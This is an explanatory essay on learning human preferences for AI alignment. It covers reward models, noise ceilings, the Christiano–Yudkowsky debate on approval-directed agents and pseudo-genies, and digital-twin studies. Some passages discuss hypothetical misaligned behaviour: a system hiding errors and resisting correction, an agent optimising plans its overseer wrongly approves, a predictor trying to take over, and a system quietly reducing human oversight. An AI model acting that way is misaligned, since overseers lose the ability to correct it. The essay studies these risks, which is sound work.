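# Can supervised learning predict human preferences fully, and how hard is that compared with other alignment tasks?

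## What it means to predict human judgements fully

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what people want. Nobody has managed to write down what people want as a list of rules, so much of the field tries to learn it from human judgements. Researchers collect judgements on many particular cases, train a model to predict the judgement a person would give on a new case, and build a system that acts on those predictions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets this out as a research programme at DeepMind. The approach is attractive mostly for a practical reason, which is that a person cannot review every action of a machine that takes thousands an hour, but a trained model can score them all at very little expense.

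Researchers disagree about how well supervised learning can predict human judgements. In December 2015 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early alignment theorists, argued over how hard it would be to make these predictions complete and correct, how dangerous the remaining errors would be, and whether a cautious system with a limited task would be easier to build. Taking a side is difficult without knowing what a complete and correct prediction of human judgement would look like.

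### From labels to a predictor

Supervised learning fits a function to examples that people have labelled, so that it gives the right label on new examples. A programmer can train a neural network to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs without defining a cat. She gathers thousands of pictures, asks people to label each one, and adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Then she tests it on pictures that she kept out of training. How well it does on them depends heavily on the training distribution, the mix of situations from which the labelled examples came.

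Approval is harder to label than whether a photo shows a cat, because one person's seven out of ten is another's five. Comparisons are easier, so in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed hired labelers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. They collected about 65,000 of these choices. They then took a language model that could already write summaries, added an output layer that gives a single score for any post and summary, and trained it to score the chosen summaries higher than the rejected ones. The result is a preference model, which most papers call a reward model.

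The link between scores and choices is a formula that goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If summary A scores 2.1 and summary B scores 1.0, the difference is 1.1. Since exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, the predicted chance that a labeler picks A is 1/1.33, or 75%. Adding 100 to both scores would not change this prediction, because it depends only on the difference. This is why Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had to set the zero point themselves in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

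Training minimizes a penalty, which for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice. If the labeler picks A in the example, the penalty is 0.29. If she picks B, it is 1.39, and the training step moves the two scores closer together. When training InstructGPT, a forerunner of later chatbots, Ouyang and colleagues got more comparisons from each sitting by asking labelers to rank four to nine responses at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

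The formula makes assumptions that may not match how people choose. It assumes that odds multiply, so if people prefer A to B by three to one, and B to C by three to one, it predicts that they prefer A to C by nine to one, whatever they would in fact choose. When people judge stretches of behaviour instead of pieces of text, the model also needs an assumption about how rewards within a stretch combine. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, note that most earlier work assumed people total the rewards within the stretch they see. Their example is two short clips of a speeding car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but has not hit it yet; in the other, it scrapes the wall and gets away. The first clip has the better total so far, but hardly anyone would prefer it. Knox and colleagues proved that choices based on totals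 do not always identify the right reward function, even with infinitely many choices, while choices based on how far each clip falls short of the best decisions do. Their alternative also predicted real people's choices better in a small grid-world task. So a model built on a wrong assumption about how people choose can stay wrong however many labels it gets.

### Right on average, right everywhere, known to be right

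When a paper reports that a preference model is 72% accurate, it means the model predicts 72% of judgements correctly, averaged over comparisons like those in the training distribution. Average accuracy is the easiest standard to measure and the weakest. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) cites a study of commercial programs that guessed gender from photographs. Several of them were wrong on 1% of white men and up to 34% of black women. On a test set of 95 white men and 5 black women, such a program would score above 97%.

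A more demanding standard is full predictive coverage. A model's predictive coverage is the range of situations in which it correctly predicts what people would judge, and it is full when that range includes every situation that matters. Average accuracy is a poor measure of coverage, since the important situations may be rare in the training distribution or absent from it. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own model, which they trained on a small number of comparisons from a fairly narrow range of summaries.

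The hardest standard is to know that the model is right before anyone relies on it. Leike and colleagues base their programme on the assumption that a model can learn a user's intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy", and they concede that current methods do poorly outside the training distribution and on inputs altered to fool them. They also prove that a correct reward function exists, provided that at least one possible history of behaviour avoids the problems in question. The function rewards the system exactly when its history is one of those that avoid the problems. The proof is sound, but it gives no method for learning that function from labels or for recognising it once learned.

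They list five sources of evidence for that: design choices, testing, interpretability (working out what the network computes inside), formal verification and theoretical guarantees. Testing is the most familiar, but showing with 95% confidence that a model errs less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 tests with no failures. Even then, the result holds only for cases drawn from the same mix as the tests.

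### Which judgement to predict

All of this assumes that the model has one settled target to predict. There are at least three candidates: what a person says he wants, what he would say if he knew more, and what would be best for him. A model could predict one of these perfectly and another poorly. For example, an American may say he wants to go to Bali on holiday, then choose Alaska when he learns that his passport won't arrive in time. A different trip might do him the most good, and he could be wrong about which one even if he knew all the facts.

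Of the three, only what a person says now is easy to collect labels for, but those labels are less reliable than they seem. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that people often answer without having an opinion, or make one up on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when the same operation is described as having "10% mortality" instead of "90% survival". In two datasets of human ratings, they found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions and did not cancel out. Dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They think people's preferences are probably real and stable where one response is clearly better than the other. The problem is concentrated in contested questions of value,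 which are the ones alignment researchers most want answered.

The second candidate is what people would say after reflection, with full information. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes it as the answer a person would give if her biases were pointed out to her and she had all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Nobody has labels for such answers, only approximations. Stiennon and colleagues provide a small one, though they didn't set out to. The researchers agreed with one another on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, and on about 95% of those they had discussed. Some of that increase may come from one colleague giving way to another. According to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, people and cultures will probably still disagree after any amount of reflection.

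The same paper notes that philosophers dispute whether anything is good apart from human judgement. It says that what is in fact good is in any case "not yet available as a target" for training. Labels can at best be evidence about it.

How to treat disagreement among raters depends on what the model is meant to predict. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes raters who stand in for the designers, raters who give evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority to decide because they represent the public. If raters stand in for the designers, a dissenting label is usually an error. If they give evidence of what a community finds offensive, the split among them is what the model should learn, and a single yes-or-no label discards it.

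### The noise ceiling

People disagree with each other and with themselves, which limits how accurate any predictor of their judgements can be. This limit is called the noise ceiling, and it cannot be read directly from how often raters agree.

Suppose a share p of raters prefers A on some item. Two raters picked at random both choose A with probability p², and both choose B with probability (1 − p)², so they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A predictor that knows p exactly can do no better than name the more popular option, and it then matches a random rater with probability max(p, 1 − p). Averaging each quantity over all items gives the agreement rate and the ceiling. They are different averages, and one does not determine the other. Here are three sets of items on which raters agree 73% of the time:

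| Make-up of the items | Two raters agree | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 46% unanimous, 54% evenly split | 73% | 73% |
| 70% split about 91 to 9, 30% evenly split | 73% | about 78% |
| All split about 84 to 16 | 73% | about 84% |

The top and bottom rows are the extremes. An item with agreement a has a ceiling of (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. This function is concave, so if average agreement stays the same, the average ceiling falls as some items move toward unanimity and others toward even splits.

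Real data contain both kinds of item. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows two pairs of summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' data, one that split its raters 11 to 11 and one that got a unanimous vote. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, a set of 10,000 comparisons of chatbot responses. It takes at least four votes per item to show where a dataset lies between the extremes. With three votes and two options, the chance that all raters agree is 1 − 3p(1 − p), which averages about 60% in every row of the table.

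Stiennon and colleagues report that, on comparisons with enough shared labels, replacing a single labeler's choice with the majority choice of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If every comparison had been either unanimous or evenly split, using the majority would not have raised agreement, because the majority choice on an evenly split comparison is as random as a single labeler's. If all comparisons had been equally contested, agreement would have risen to about 78%. The reported 77% is close to this second case, so the ceiling for those summaries is near the top of its range, if the researchers chose much as the labelers did.

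Ouyang and colleagues' preference models predicted the choices of their training labelers 72.4% of the time, and those of labelers left out of training 69.6% of the time. The training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which the models nearly matched. If the ceiling was near 84%, however, the models were still more than eleven points below it. *TripScore* (2025), a work on scoring travel plans, explicitly converts 71.7% agreement on a three-way choice into a ceiling of about 84% by assuming that every item is equally noisy. That assumption gives the highest ceiling the agreement rate allows.

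*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows how imprecise such estimates are when each item has few raters. For texts labelled with seven emotion classes by about 3.4 raters each, estimates of the lowest achievable error ranged from 26% to 39%, depending on the statistical method. The only claim that held up under the paper's strictest checks was that at least about a third of a typical classifier's error is irreducible. The ceiling also depends on the scoring rule. The limits in the table apply to a predictor scored against one random rater. If it were scored against the majority of three, it could reach 93% in the bottom row but only 73% in the top row. Some disagreement also comes from carelessness, which better labelling would remove.

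Fitting a separate model to each person would account for differences between individuals, but it would not raise the accuracy ceiling to 100%, because people sometimes choose differently when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and chose the same side in 51 of them (68%). They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The arithmetic above, applied to one person on two days instead of two raters, puts the ceiling between 68% and 80%. This estimate is rough because the sample is tiny and people could also answer "about the same".

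"Fully accurate" therefore has to mean getting the probabilities right, not matching every label. If 75% of people would choose A, the model should give A a probability of 75%. Simple accuracy does not test for this, because a model that gives A 75% and one that gives it 99% both predict A, and both match three labels in four. The training penalty averages 0.56 for the first model and 1.16 for the second, and it is lowest exactly when the predicted probability equals the true share. A system that acts on its predictions needs those probabilities, because it can reasonably go ahead on a 99–1 split but should stop and ask on a 55–45 one. Such a system also chooses which situations to bring about. If it always picks the action with the highest predicted approval, it will tend to pick actions whose approval the model overestimates, so errors too rare to affect the average much can determine what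 it does.

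## The 2015 exchange over a system that acts on predicted instructions

Paul Christiano uses the term "approval-directed agent" for a system that always takes the action with the highest predicted approval. He set out the idea in *Approval directed agents* on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, many of them on alignment. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky had their December 2015 exchange in the site's comment threads.

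In Christiano's example, an agent called Arthur estimates how an overseer called Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely has to rate anything himself, so he can oversee many Arthurs at once. Arthur can also predict how Hugh would rate an action after hours of thought, even when Arthur itself decides in a fraction of a second. However, Arthur can't act on insights that Hugh wouldn't recognise, so in chess it plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win.

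Christiano likes the design mainly because he expects it to fail gracefully. A system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake and resist anyone who tries to fix it. But if Hugh feels apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur just does sloppy work, and Hugh will soon notice unless he approved of actions that concealed the problem.

Even perfect predictions don't guarantee good behaviour, because Hugh may rate actions unhelpfully. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting 0.01, so Arthur drives across. One of Christiano's remedies is for Hugh to penalise a wrong crossing heavily and excess caution only slightly. If waiting at a sound bridge earned 0.995, for instance, Arthur would wait.

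Christiano was less comfortable with the supervised learning version of Arthur, which learns approval only from labelled examples. He thought it might be fine with enough caution, but he wouldn't have wanted to use it in a high-stakes situation.

Christiano's wider category of act-based agents includes approval-directed agents, imitation learners, which do what the user would tell them to do, and narrow value learners, which do what the user would prefer them to do. All of them act on people's short-term preferences about what to do next. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano compares the right behaviour to a point surrounded by a massive crater of good-enough behaviours. An agent that behaves well enough will ask the user what to do and won't manipulate them, and Christiano expects this to lead it to the right behaviour eventually. The drawback of act-based agents is that they have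 only as much foresight as their users.

### Replacing the person with a prediction

Yudkowsky favoured a limited-task system, which Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines as one that follows a series of human orders, each achievable with bounded effort. People do the long-range thinking and choose the tasks. The system can ask questions before and during each task, and it describes its plans so people can check them.

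In the comments on that article, Christiano argued that actually asking people adds little safety and has a large drawback. The only advantage he could see was that a system that asks people makes no errors in predicting them. The drawback, in his view, was that a person has to take part in every medium- or long-term decision. To decide well, she may need advice from other AI systems, which in turn need decisions from people, so he thought the human effort could grow exponentially.

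Yudkowsky agreed that avoiding prediction errors was the advantage, but he thought it was a large one. He doubted that supervised learning could predict people fully and correctly. He thought it was plausibly a lot easier to get a cautious system to make a burrito without predicting what anyone would think of the long-run consequences. Christiano doubted that this was easier. He argued that a system told to do no harm has to predict what its user would describe as a harm.

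To isolate the disagreement, Christiano constructed what he called a pseudo-genie ("genie" being the pair's word for a limited-task system). The construction has four steps:

1. Start with a limited-task system that behaves safely as long as it consults people.
2. Find every point at which it would consult a person or give one a chance to intervene.
3. At each of these points, consult the real person with some small probability.
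4. The rest of the time, predict how the person would respond and carry on as if she had.

For example, a system that buys supplies for a hospital might ask a manager about 1,000 orders a week. A pseudo-genie built from it might ask her about ten and predict her answers on the other 990. The two systems would otherwise be the same, so any new danger has to come from the 990 predictions or from how the manager's behaviour changes when she sees only ten orders.

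The ten real consultations are useful even when the predictions are good. In Arbital's article on approval-directed agents, Christiano advises Hugh to make Arthur sometimes consult him in high-stakes settings, even if Arthur correctly knows what Hugh wants. Otherwise Arthur wouldn't ask when it wrongly believes it knows.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

Christiano made two claims about this construction. His weak claim is that the pseudo-genie will fail catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original system also fails catastrophically. His strong claim is that, if the person behaves sensibly, the pseudo-genie will fail catastrophically only if it makes a prediction that "seems obviously and badly wrong" or the original system also fails catastrophically.

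The weak claim is close to a tautology, since the two systems differ only where one uses a prediction instead of an answer. Christiano said the claim seemed obvious but conceded that its relevance was less obvious, because even the best possible predictor is sometimes wrong. The strong claim matters more because, if it is true, engineers need only a predictor that avoids blunders, not one with complete coverage. He set aside the difficulty that the system might come to expect that it is inside a simulation in which a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the person, which could make its predictions badly wrong.

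In a reply dated 31 December, Yudkowsky (2015) accepted most of the weak claim, with conditions. People must answer as they would have if they had gone through the previous 99 questions, which the system only simulated. The pseudo-genie must also not create new opportunities to optimise against its operators. He noted that a very detailed prediction of a person might be a conscious mind, and that the claim holds only if harm to such minds does not count as a catastrophe.

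Yudkowsky's main doubt was about the predictions. He expected that most of the limited-task systems he thought worth building could not be turned into working pseudo-genies, because they could not make "knowably reliably accurate predictions" at the most critical moments. If a system could reliably predict all the orders it would receive, he thought converting it would probably take much less effort than building it had. He allowed that predicting every order might be possible if a programmer's brain were examined at the molecular level. The two men therefore came close to agreeing on the weak claim, but they disagreed about how well the systems in question would predict.

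### Errors that are obvious only to people

Yudkowsky's main objection to the strong claim concerns the words "obviously and badly wrong". He asks the reader to imagine ten barrels that a person can look into but a machine can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth contains white balls. The machine predicts "red", and the person shouts that red is nothing like white. The error is obvious to her, but "red" was a reasonable prediction from the machine's data.

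The barrels stand for questions of value or philosophy whose answers can't be worked out from earlier answers. A manager who has approved every cheaper brand of bandage might refuse one made with forced labour. If no earlier order raised the issue, a system couldn't predict her refusal from her past approvals. Yudkowsky wants to keep people involved because they may object to things that a good modeller wouldn't expect them to object to.

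A predictor can reduce the danger by staying somewhat uncertain. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a probability from a run of results, gives a 10/11 chance that the next barrel is red after nine red barrels in a row. The remaining 9% chance of another answer is ample reason to ask before acting. But after 999 red barrels, the remaining chance is only 0.1%. The predictor would then need some other sign that the next barrel is different, and it has none in Yudkowsky's example.

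Christiano answered a similar objection in a comment on Arbital, saying that everything depends on how hard it is to notice that a prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. That seems right, and it narrows the dispute. For the strong claim to hold, a system must be able to tell that the tenth barrel is unlike the others, but it doesn't need to know what is in it.

### An objection raised once in a hundred rounds

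Yudkowsky also worried about small errors that add up. He imagined a system designed to have a person perform ten checks from different angles. Suppose, for example, that she has a 40% chance of catching a given flaw on each check. Predicting a miss is reasonable each time, because a miss is more likely than a catch, but the predicted person then never catches the flaw. If the checks are independent, the real person has a 1 − 0.6^10, or 99.4%, chance of catching it at least once. Yudkowsky thought this exact case unlikely because one person's misses tend to be related, so the original system would probably fail somewhere as well.

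He found a slower version more worrying. Suppose there is something important that a person would say in about one round of commands in 100, and that disaster follows if nobody says it in 100 rounds. In any single round the likeliest prediction is that she won't say it. If the rounds are independent, the chance that she says it at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Several ways of replacing her give very different results:

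| How the system gets its answers | Chance that the objection comes up within 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| Asks the person every time | 63% |
| Always uses the likeliest answer | 0% |
| Uses the likeliest answer, but asks the person in a random 1% of rounds | 1% |
| Samples answers, giving the objection its true 1% chance | 63% |
| Samples answers, giving the objection a 0.1% chance | about 10% |
| Asks the person whenever an objection has at least a 1% chance | 63%, after asking her 100 times |

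A system that always uses the most likely answer can fail here even if its predictions are perfectly calibrated. It could assign the objection a 1% chance in every round and still never produce it. Occasional spot checks hardly help, because a check would have to fall in the same round in which the person would have objected.

Sampling means drawing each answer at random, in proportion to its predicted probability. This restores the 63%, but only if the system has learned that the chance is 1% and not 0.1%, and few labels provide evidence of that. There is a 37% chance that none of 100 labelled rounds of this kind contains the objection. Sampling reproduces the person's rare bad orders along with her rare good objections.

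Christiano suggested training a classifier to flag instructions that have a 1% chance of drawing a vigorous objection. He thought it could find most of the instructions that a person would in fact object to vigorously. In Yudkowsky's case, it would flag every round. If the system stops and asks at every flag, the pseudo-genie becomes the original system again and takes as much human time. The person also still stays silent in 37% of runs, unless the system tells her what it predicts she might object to. If it does tell her, it may do better than the original, because someone who would rarely think of a problem unprompted may recognise it at once when it is described.

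With any fixed threshold, the system misses objections whose predicted chance falls below it. An objection with a 0.9% chance in each round never triggers the flag, although a person asked every time would raise it at least once in 60% of runs of 100 rounds. The system could catch many of these objections by adding up the chances over a whole project and asking the person once the total gets large. This is a modest change to Christiano's proposal, but it still requires good estimates of small probabilities.

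Yudkowsky expected Christiano to point out that the rounds may not be independent. Suppose the person always objects exactly once in 100 rounds, with each round equally likely. If she has not yet objected, the chance that she objects next is 1% in round 1, 2% in round 51, 50% in round 99 and 100% in round 100. Predicting silence in the last round would then be a glaring error, as the strong claim requires. Yudkowsky answered that a system with partial coverage might well make that error. There might also be no last round, only a gradual decline over a million simulated ones.

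### Ordinary mistakes and alien goals

In the Arbital thread, Christiano argued that the system's prediction errors wouldn't be of the dangerous kind, though he never claimed there would be none. The catastrophe he and Yudkowsky both feared was "intelligent optimization of alien goals", meaning a capable system that works hard for something nobody wants. Christiano thought that anyone who calls mispredictions catastrophic has to explain how they lead to that. Otherwise, in his view, the system does something people don't quite want for a while, much like any other mistake in its work.

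Using death as his test case, he said he fully expected the pseudo-genie not to predict that he would give instructions that would predictably get him killed, except in unusual cases, such as when he had agreed to die. Getting this right takes only the vaguest understanding of people. He then asked whether losing control of one's machines is so much subtler than dying that a predictor would get it wrong. Yudkowsky answered that they did disagree about this.

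Christiano's argument is convincing for blatant outcomes but less so for slow ones. If the hospital system mispredicts the manager's taste in gloves, someone complains and she changes the order. Now suppose it predicts that she would be happy to review one order in 200 instead of one in 100, and a few months later one in 400. Each prediction is plausible and perhaps only slightly wrong, but each error makes the next one harder to notice, even though the system isn't pursuing an alien goal. Calling mispredictions transient assumes that people can still see and reverse them. His construction offers some protection because the designers choose how often the system consults a real person. That protection fails if the system can change the frequency whenever it predicts that the designers would want it to.

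Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes a more cautious use of the same models, in which predictions of human approval and disapproval supplement direct oversight. If a model misses an objection, the person is no worse off than she would be without it, provided she hasn't started to rely on it.

### Plans that people would wrongly approve

For more advanced systems, Yudkowsky had a different complaint that didn't depend on prediction errors. An approval-directed agent might search for a plan, correctly predict that its overseer would approve it, and kill him by carrying it out. The search would have found one of the cases in which he approves something extreme by mistake. In the Arbital thread, Yudkowsky said that a design that never kills anyone unless it makes a factual error would be a full solution, in principle, to building friendly AI, but he didn't think Christiano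 had presented one.

Strictly speaking, this doesn't contradict the weak claim, which is only that if a system works well with human involvement, people can build one that works well with very little. If a real person would also have approved the fatal plan, the original system fails too. Christiano acknowledged this limit when he described the pseudo-genie as one step of ten in his approach.

However, the substitution can make wrongly approved plans more common, which is why Yudkowsky listed new opportunities to optimise against the operators among his conditions. Suppose that one candidate plan in 100,000 is harmful but would win a person's approval. If the system shows her 20 plans, the chance that she sees such a plan is about 0.02%. If it tests a million plans against a model of her, it should find about ten such plans, and it may rank them highest. This would happen even if the model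 copied her judgement perfectly. Christiano agreed that something may go wrong if plans are "optimized for not being classified as objectionable", and said that this should never happen.

According to Arbital's article on approval-directed agents, Christiano suggested preventing this by applying the same rule to the agent's internal steps. Arthur would perform a calculation only because Hugh would rate that calculation highly. Since Hugh would not approve of a search for mistakes in his own ratings, Arthur would not run one. This answers the objection if Arthur can predict Hugh's approval of billions of small computations. Christiano admitted that there are far more data on what leads to what than on what users approve of. He thought the most important follow-up question was probably whether anyone could realistically build such an agent without goal-directed behaviour inside it.

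Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, has recently defended the core of the idea, though he rejects the training methods Christiano later built around it. He starts from a distinction that Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, drew between two kinds of agent. The first tries to get a good evaluation from its overseer and will deceive him if that works. The second judges each plan by what its overseer would think of it now, so it will reject a plan to deceive him because the plan would appall him, even if he might be pleased afterwards.

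Byrnes thinks people sometimes work like this. A man who prides himself on his honesty may badly want the approval of someone he admires, but he won't lie to get it, because when he considers lying, he imagines how that person would react. If Byrnes is right, an agent can judge its plans by another person's imagined approval and still have high general intelligence. No one could be sure of that from Christiano's definitions alone.

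Byrnes acknowledges that the machine needs a learned substitute for the overseer, and that the substitute may differ from the real person. The admired person in the example might not care about honesty at all. The substitute also limits what the agent can do, because an overseer who has never heard of some new physical process can't judge a plan that relies on it. When asked whether this leads to a safe design, he says he doesn't know. His argument is a good reply to the claim that an approval-directed agent must end up manipulating its overseer, but it doesn't help with predictive coverage, which he leaves open.

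### Predicting someone who plans

Mispredictions would be more dangerous if a good predictor of people had to be a planner itself. Predicting a strong chess player's next move is hard without working out which moves are good. The same may be true of an engineer's design, a general's orders, or the instructions a pseudo-genie has to predict, because they also come from people who are trying to achieve something.

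In a comment on Arbital, Christiano reports how Yudkowsky turned this into an objection. A predictor trained on human choices might learn to predict that people take and approve whatever action maximises expected utility, with a definition of utility that doesn't quite match theirs. It would then compute the best action under that definition, and that action could kill the users. This would give Christiano the link he had asked for between an ordinary prediction error and the optimisation of alien goals.

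Christiano was unconvinced. He wrote that predicting someone would endorse his own death looks comically bad to a person, and that the question is how much this is only because people are predicting other people. He still thought it was pretty easy to predict that people generally won't endorse actions that kill them.

A more elaborate version of the objection concerns how a predictor uses its computing time. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reconstruct it from something Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. Very good prediction sometimes requires deciding what to think about next. A component that decides this well has the goal of predicting accurately, and most goals are easier to reach with total control over humanity and its resources. The component might notice this and try to take over.

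They reply that such a component would have no reason to believe it can affect the outside world. It has to understand the world to predict people, but its own choices have only ever changed a computation. The simplest theory that fits its experience is that its choices change nothing else, at least until the computation is over, and nothing after that can affect the accuracy of the prediction. They also argue that a subroutine that simulates a person's plan to build computers may produce a list of emails to send, but no computers get built unless something sends the emails.

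They also offer a simpler argument that imitating people is a safe target. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. A machine that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and training discourages poor imitations. The same reasoning applies to a predictor that predicts what would work best instead of what a person would do. People never behave like optimal planners that start by seizing the world, so a capable learner should easily distinguish the two.

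This is a strong reply to the claim that prediction is dangerous in itself, but only a partial defense of a pseudo-genie. A pseudo-genie passes predicted instructions to a system that carries them out, perhaps with abilities no human has, so its predictions do lead to actions such as sending emails. Cohen and Hutter also assume an advanced imitator that has learned to imitate people well, whereas Yudkowsky doubted whether the systems people actually build would predict well at the critical moments.

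An approval-directed agent has even less protection, because it doesn't imitate anyone. It looks for the action with the highest predicted rating, which may be one that no person would have thought of. Ryan Carey made this point in a comment on Christiano's Arbital article about act-based agents. He accepted that if the agent samples from the range of things people do, actions near the good ones might also be good. But if it optimises, he expected it to find unforeseen extremes, some of them catastrophic. So the safety of predicting people depends heavily on whether the system samples from its predictions or searches for the plan that scores best on them.

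### Whether anyone can test it in time

In another Arbital thread, about a system told to paint all cars pink, Christiano proposed a way to settle such disputes. He wanted to turn as many alignment problems as possible into learning problems. For example, people would reject plans with huge side effects, and the agent would learn from those rejections to avoid such plans. Researchers could then find out which parts are hard to learn and work on those. He argued that hand-coded solutions have a poor record in AI compared with learned ones, so it seemed odd to start by solving each problem by hand. He and Yudkowsky each thought the other was wrong about which parts would be hard, but Christiano hoped they could agree that it was an empirical question.

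Yudkowsky didn't dispute that or object to trying both approaches in parallel. He suspected that they also disagreed about policy, because he thought it very dangerous to rely on a system whose workings nobody understands at an abstract level. The two argued again in 2018 about whether a learned model's errors are too irregular to remove.

Yudkowsky was nervous that experiments might not settle the matter before the point where a mistake would be fatal. If simple learning systems behaved badly, Christiano could say that more predictive power would fix it, and Yudkowsky would doubt that the world would last long enough to find out. If a toy model seemed to learn a concept perfectly, Yudkowsky would say that its test problems were the same as its training problems. Christiano could reply that a superhuman system would generalise across much larger differences, but the experiment would not have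 tested that.

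## Simulated survey respondents: how well models predict particular people

Since 2024, several research groups have tested how well language models predict particular people, as a pseudo-genie would have to do whenever it didn't consult its overseer. They collect a lot of information about a real person, put it in the model's prompt and tell the model to answer new questions as that person would. Then they ask the person the same questions and compare the answers. Many of these groups call the simulated person a digital twin.

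### A thousand interviews

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 Americans whose mix of ages, races, regions and politics resembled the country's. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for another project. It asked about their life stories and their views on matters such as policing, and improvised follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words.

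The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' attitudes and behaviour. They also took a personality test, played five economic games with money at stake and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they did all of it again, so the researchers could see how often their answers stayed the same.

In April 2026 the team released a revised version under a new title, *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*. In it, a model given people's interviews reaches 83% of their own consistency on the social survey. A model given their answers to other survey questions reaches 82%, one given both reaches 86%, and one given only demographic facts reaches 74%. These figures give little support to the 2024 version's conclusion that interviews give a model more information about people than surveys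 do.

The models were worse at predicting what people do with money. In the economic games, the 2024 version reports a correlation of 0.66 between predictions and behaviour. Predictions based on interviews were not significantly more accurate than those based only on age, gender, race and politics.

In the experiments, the simulated participants reproduced the same four results out of five that the real participants did, and their effect sizes correlated with the real ones at 0.98. That correlation rests on only five points, though, and one experiment had an effect about ten times larger than any other, which would produce a high correlation almost by itself. In the other three successful experiments, the simulated effects were three to nine times too large.

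### What dividing by consistency hides

The 2024 version shows where such percentages come from. The model picked the same survey answer as the person 68.85% of the time, and people matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.85. This division is reasonable because a model shouldn't be penalized for failing to predict an answer that the person changes two weeks later. But "85% as accurate" makes it sound as if only 15% of the work is left.

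A program that picks answers at random would match 27% of people's answers, which is already 33% of their consistency, so the 74% that a model gets from demographics is a more useful starting point. The interview closes about a third of the remaining gap to 100% (9 points of 26), and the interview and surveys together close a little under half.

A perfect predictor would usually score above 100% on this scale, because the noise ceiling is usually higher than people's consistency with themselves.

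The score from random guessing matters even more for Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that many later studies use. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans roughly 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and opinions, and kept 88 of the questions for testing. The simulated respondents, or twins, were 71.7% accurate on these, which is 88% of the 81.7% that people scored when they answered the same questions again. However, this measure gives partial credit for near misses, and random guessing scores 59.2%. The twins' accuracy was therefore only 56% of the way from the random-guessing score to people's own score.

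A model can also score well by predicting how people in general answer. Suppose nearly everyone says they would return a lost wallet, and hardly anyone says they enjoy waiting in line. A model that predicts the most common answer for everyone will be right about most people on both questions without using any information about them as individuals. To test whether a model can predict how individuals differ, researchers have to check, for each question, whether it predicts higher answers for the people who gave higher answers.

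### Twins on new questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a given article or apply for a given job. The twins, which ran on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions.

| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
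|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No facts about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Nearly all the model's accuracy comes from information about people in general. Adding hundreds of a person's own answers to the demographic facts raised accuracy by 0.002, which is not statistically significant. The extra answers did help the model distinguish between people, raising the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197, but that still accounts for only about 4% of the variation between them.

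Correlation can improve without accuracy improving, because a model can put two people in the right order and still get both of their answers wrong. If one person rates her lack of control at 2 out of 7 and another rates his at 4, predictions of 3 for both are each off by one point. Predictions of 3 and 5 are also each off by one point, but they put the two people in the right order.

The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers of a model given no personal information than to those of the people they simulated. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar pattern for personality questionnaires, where models often stayed near the population average, though GPT-4 was a partial exception.

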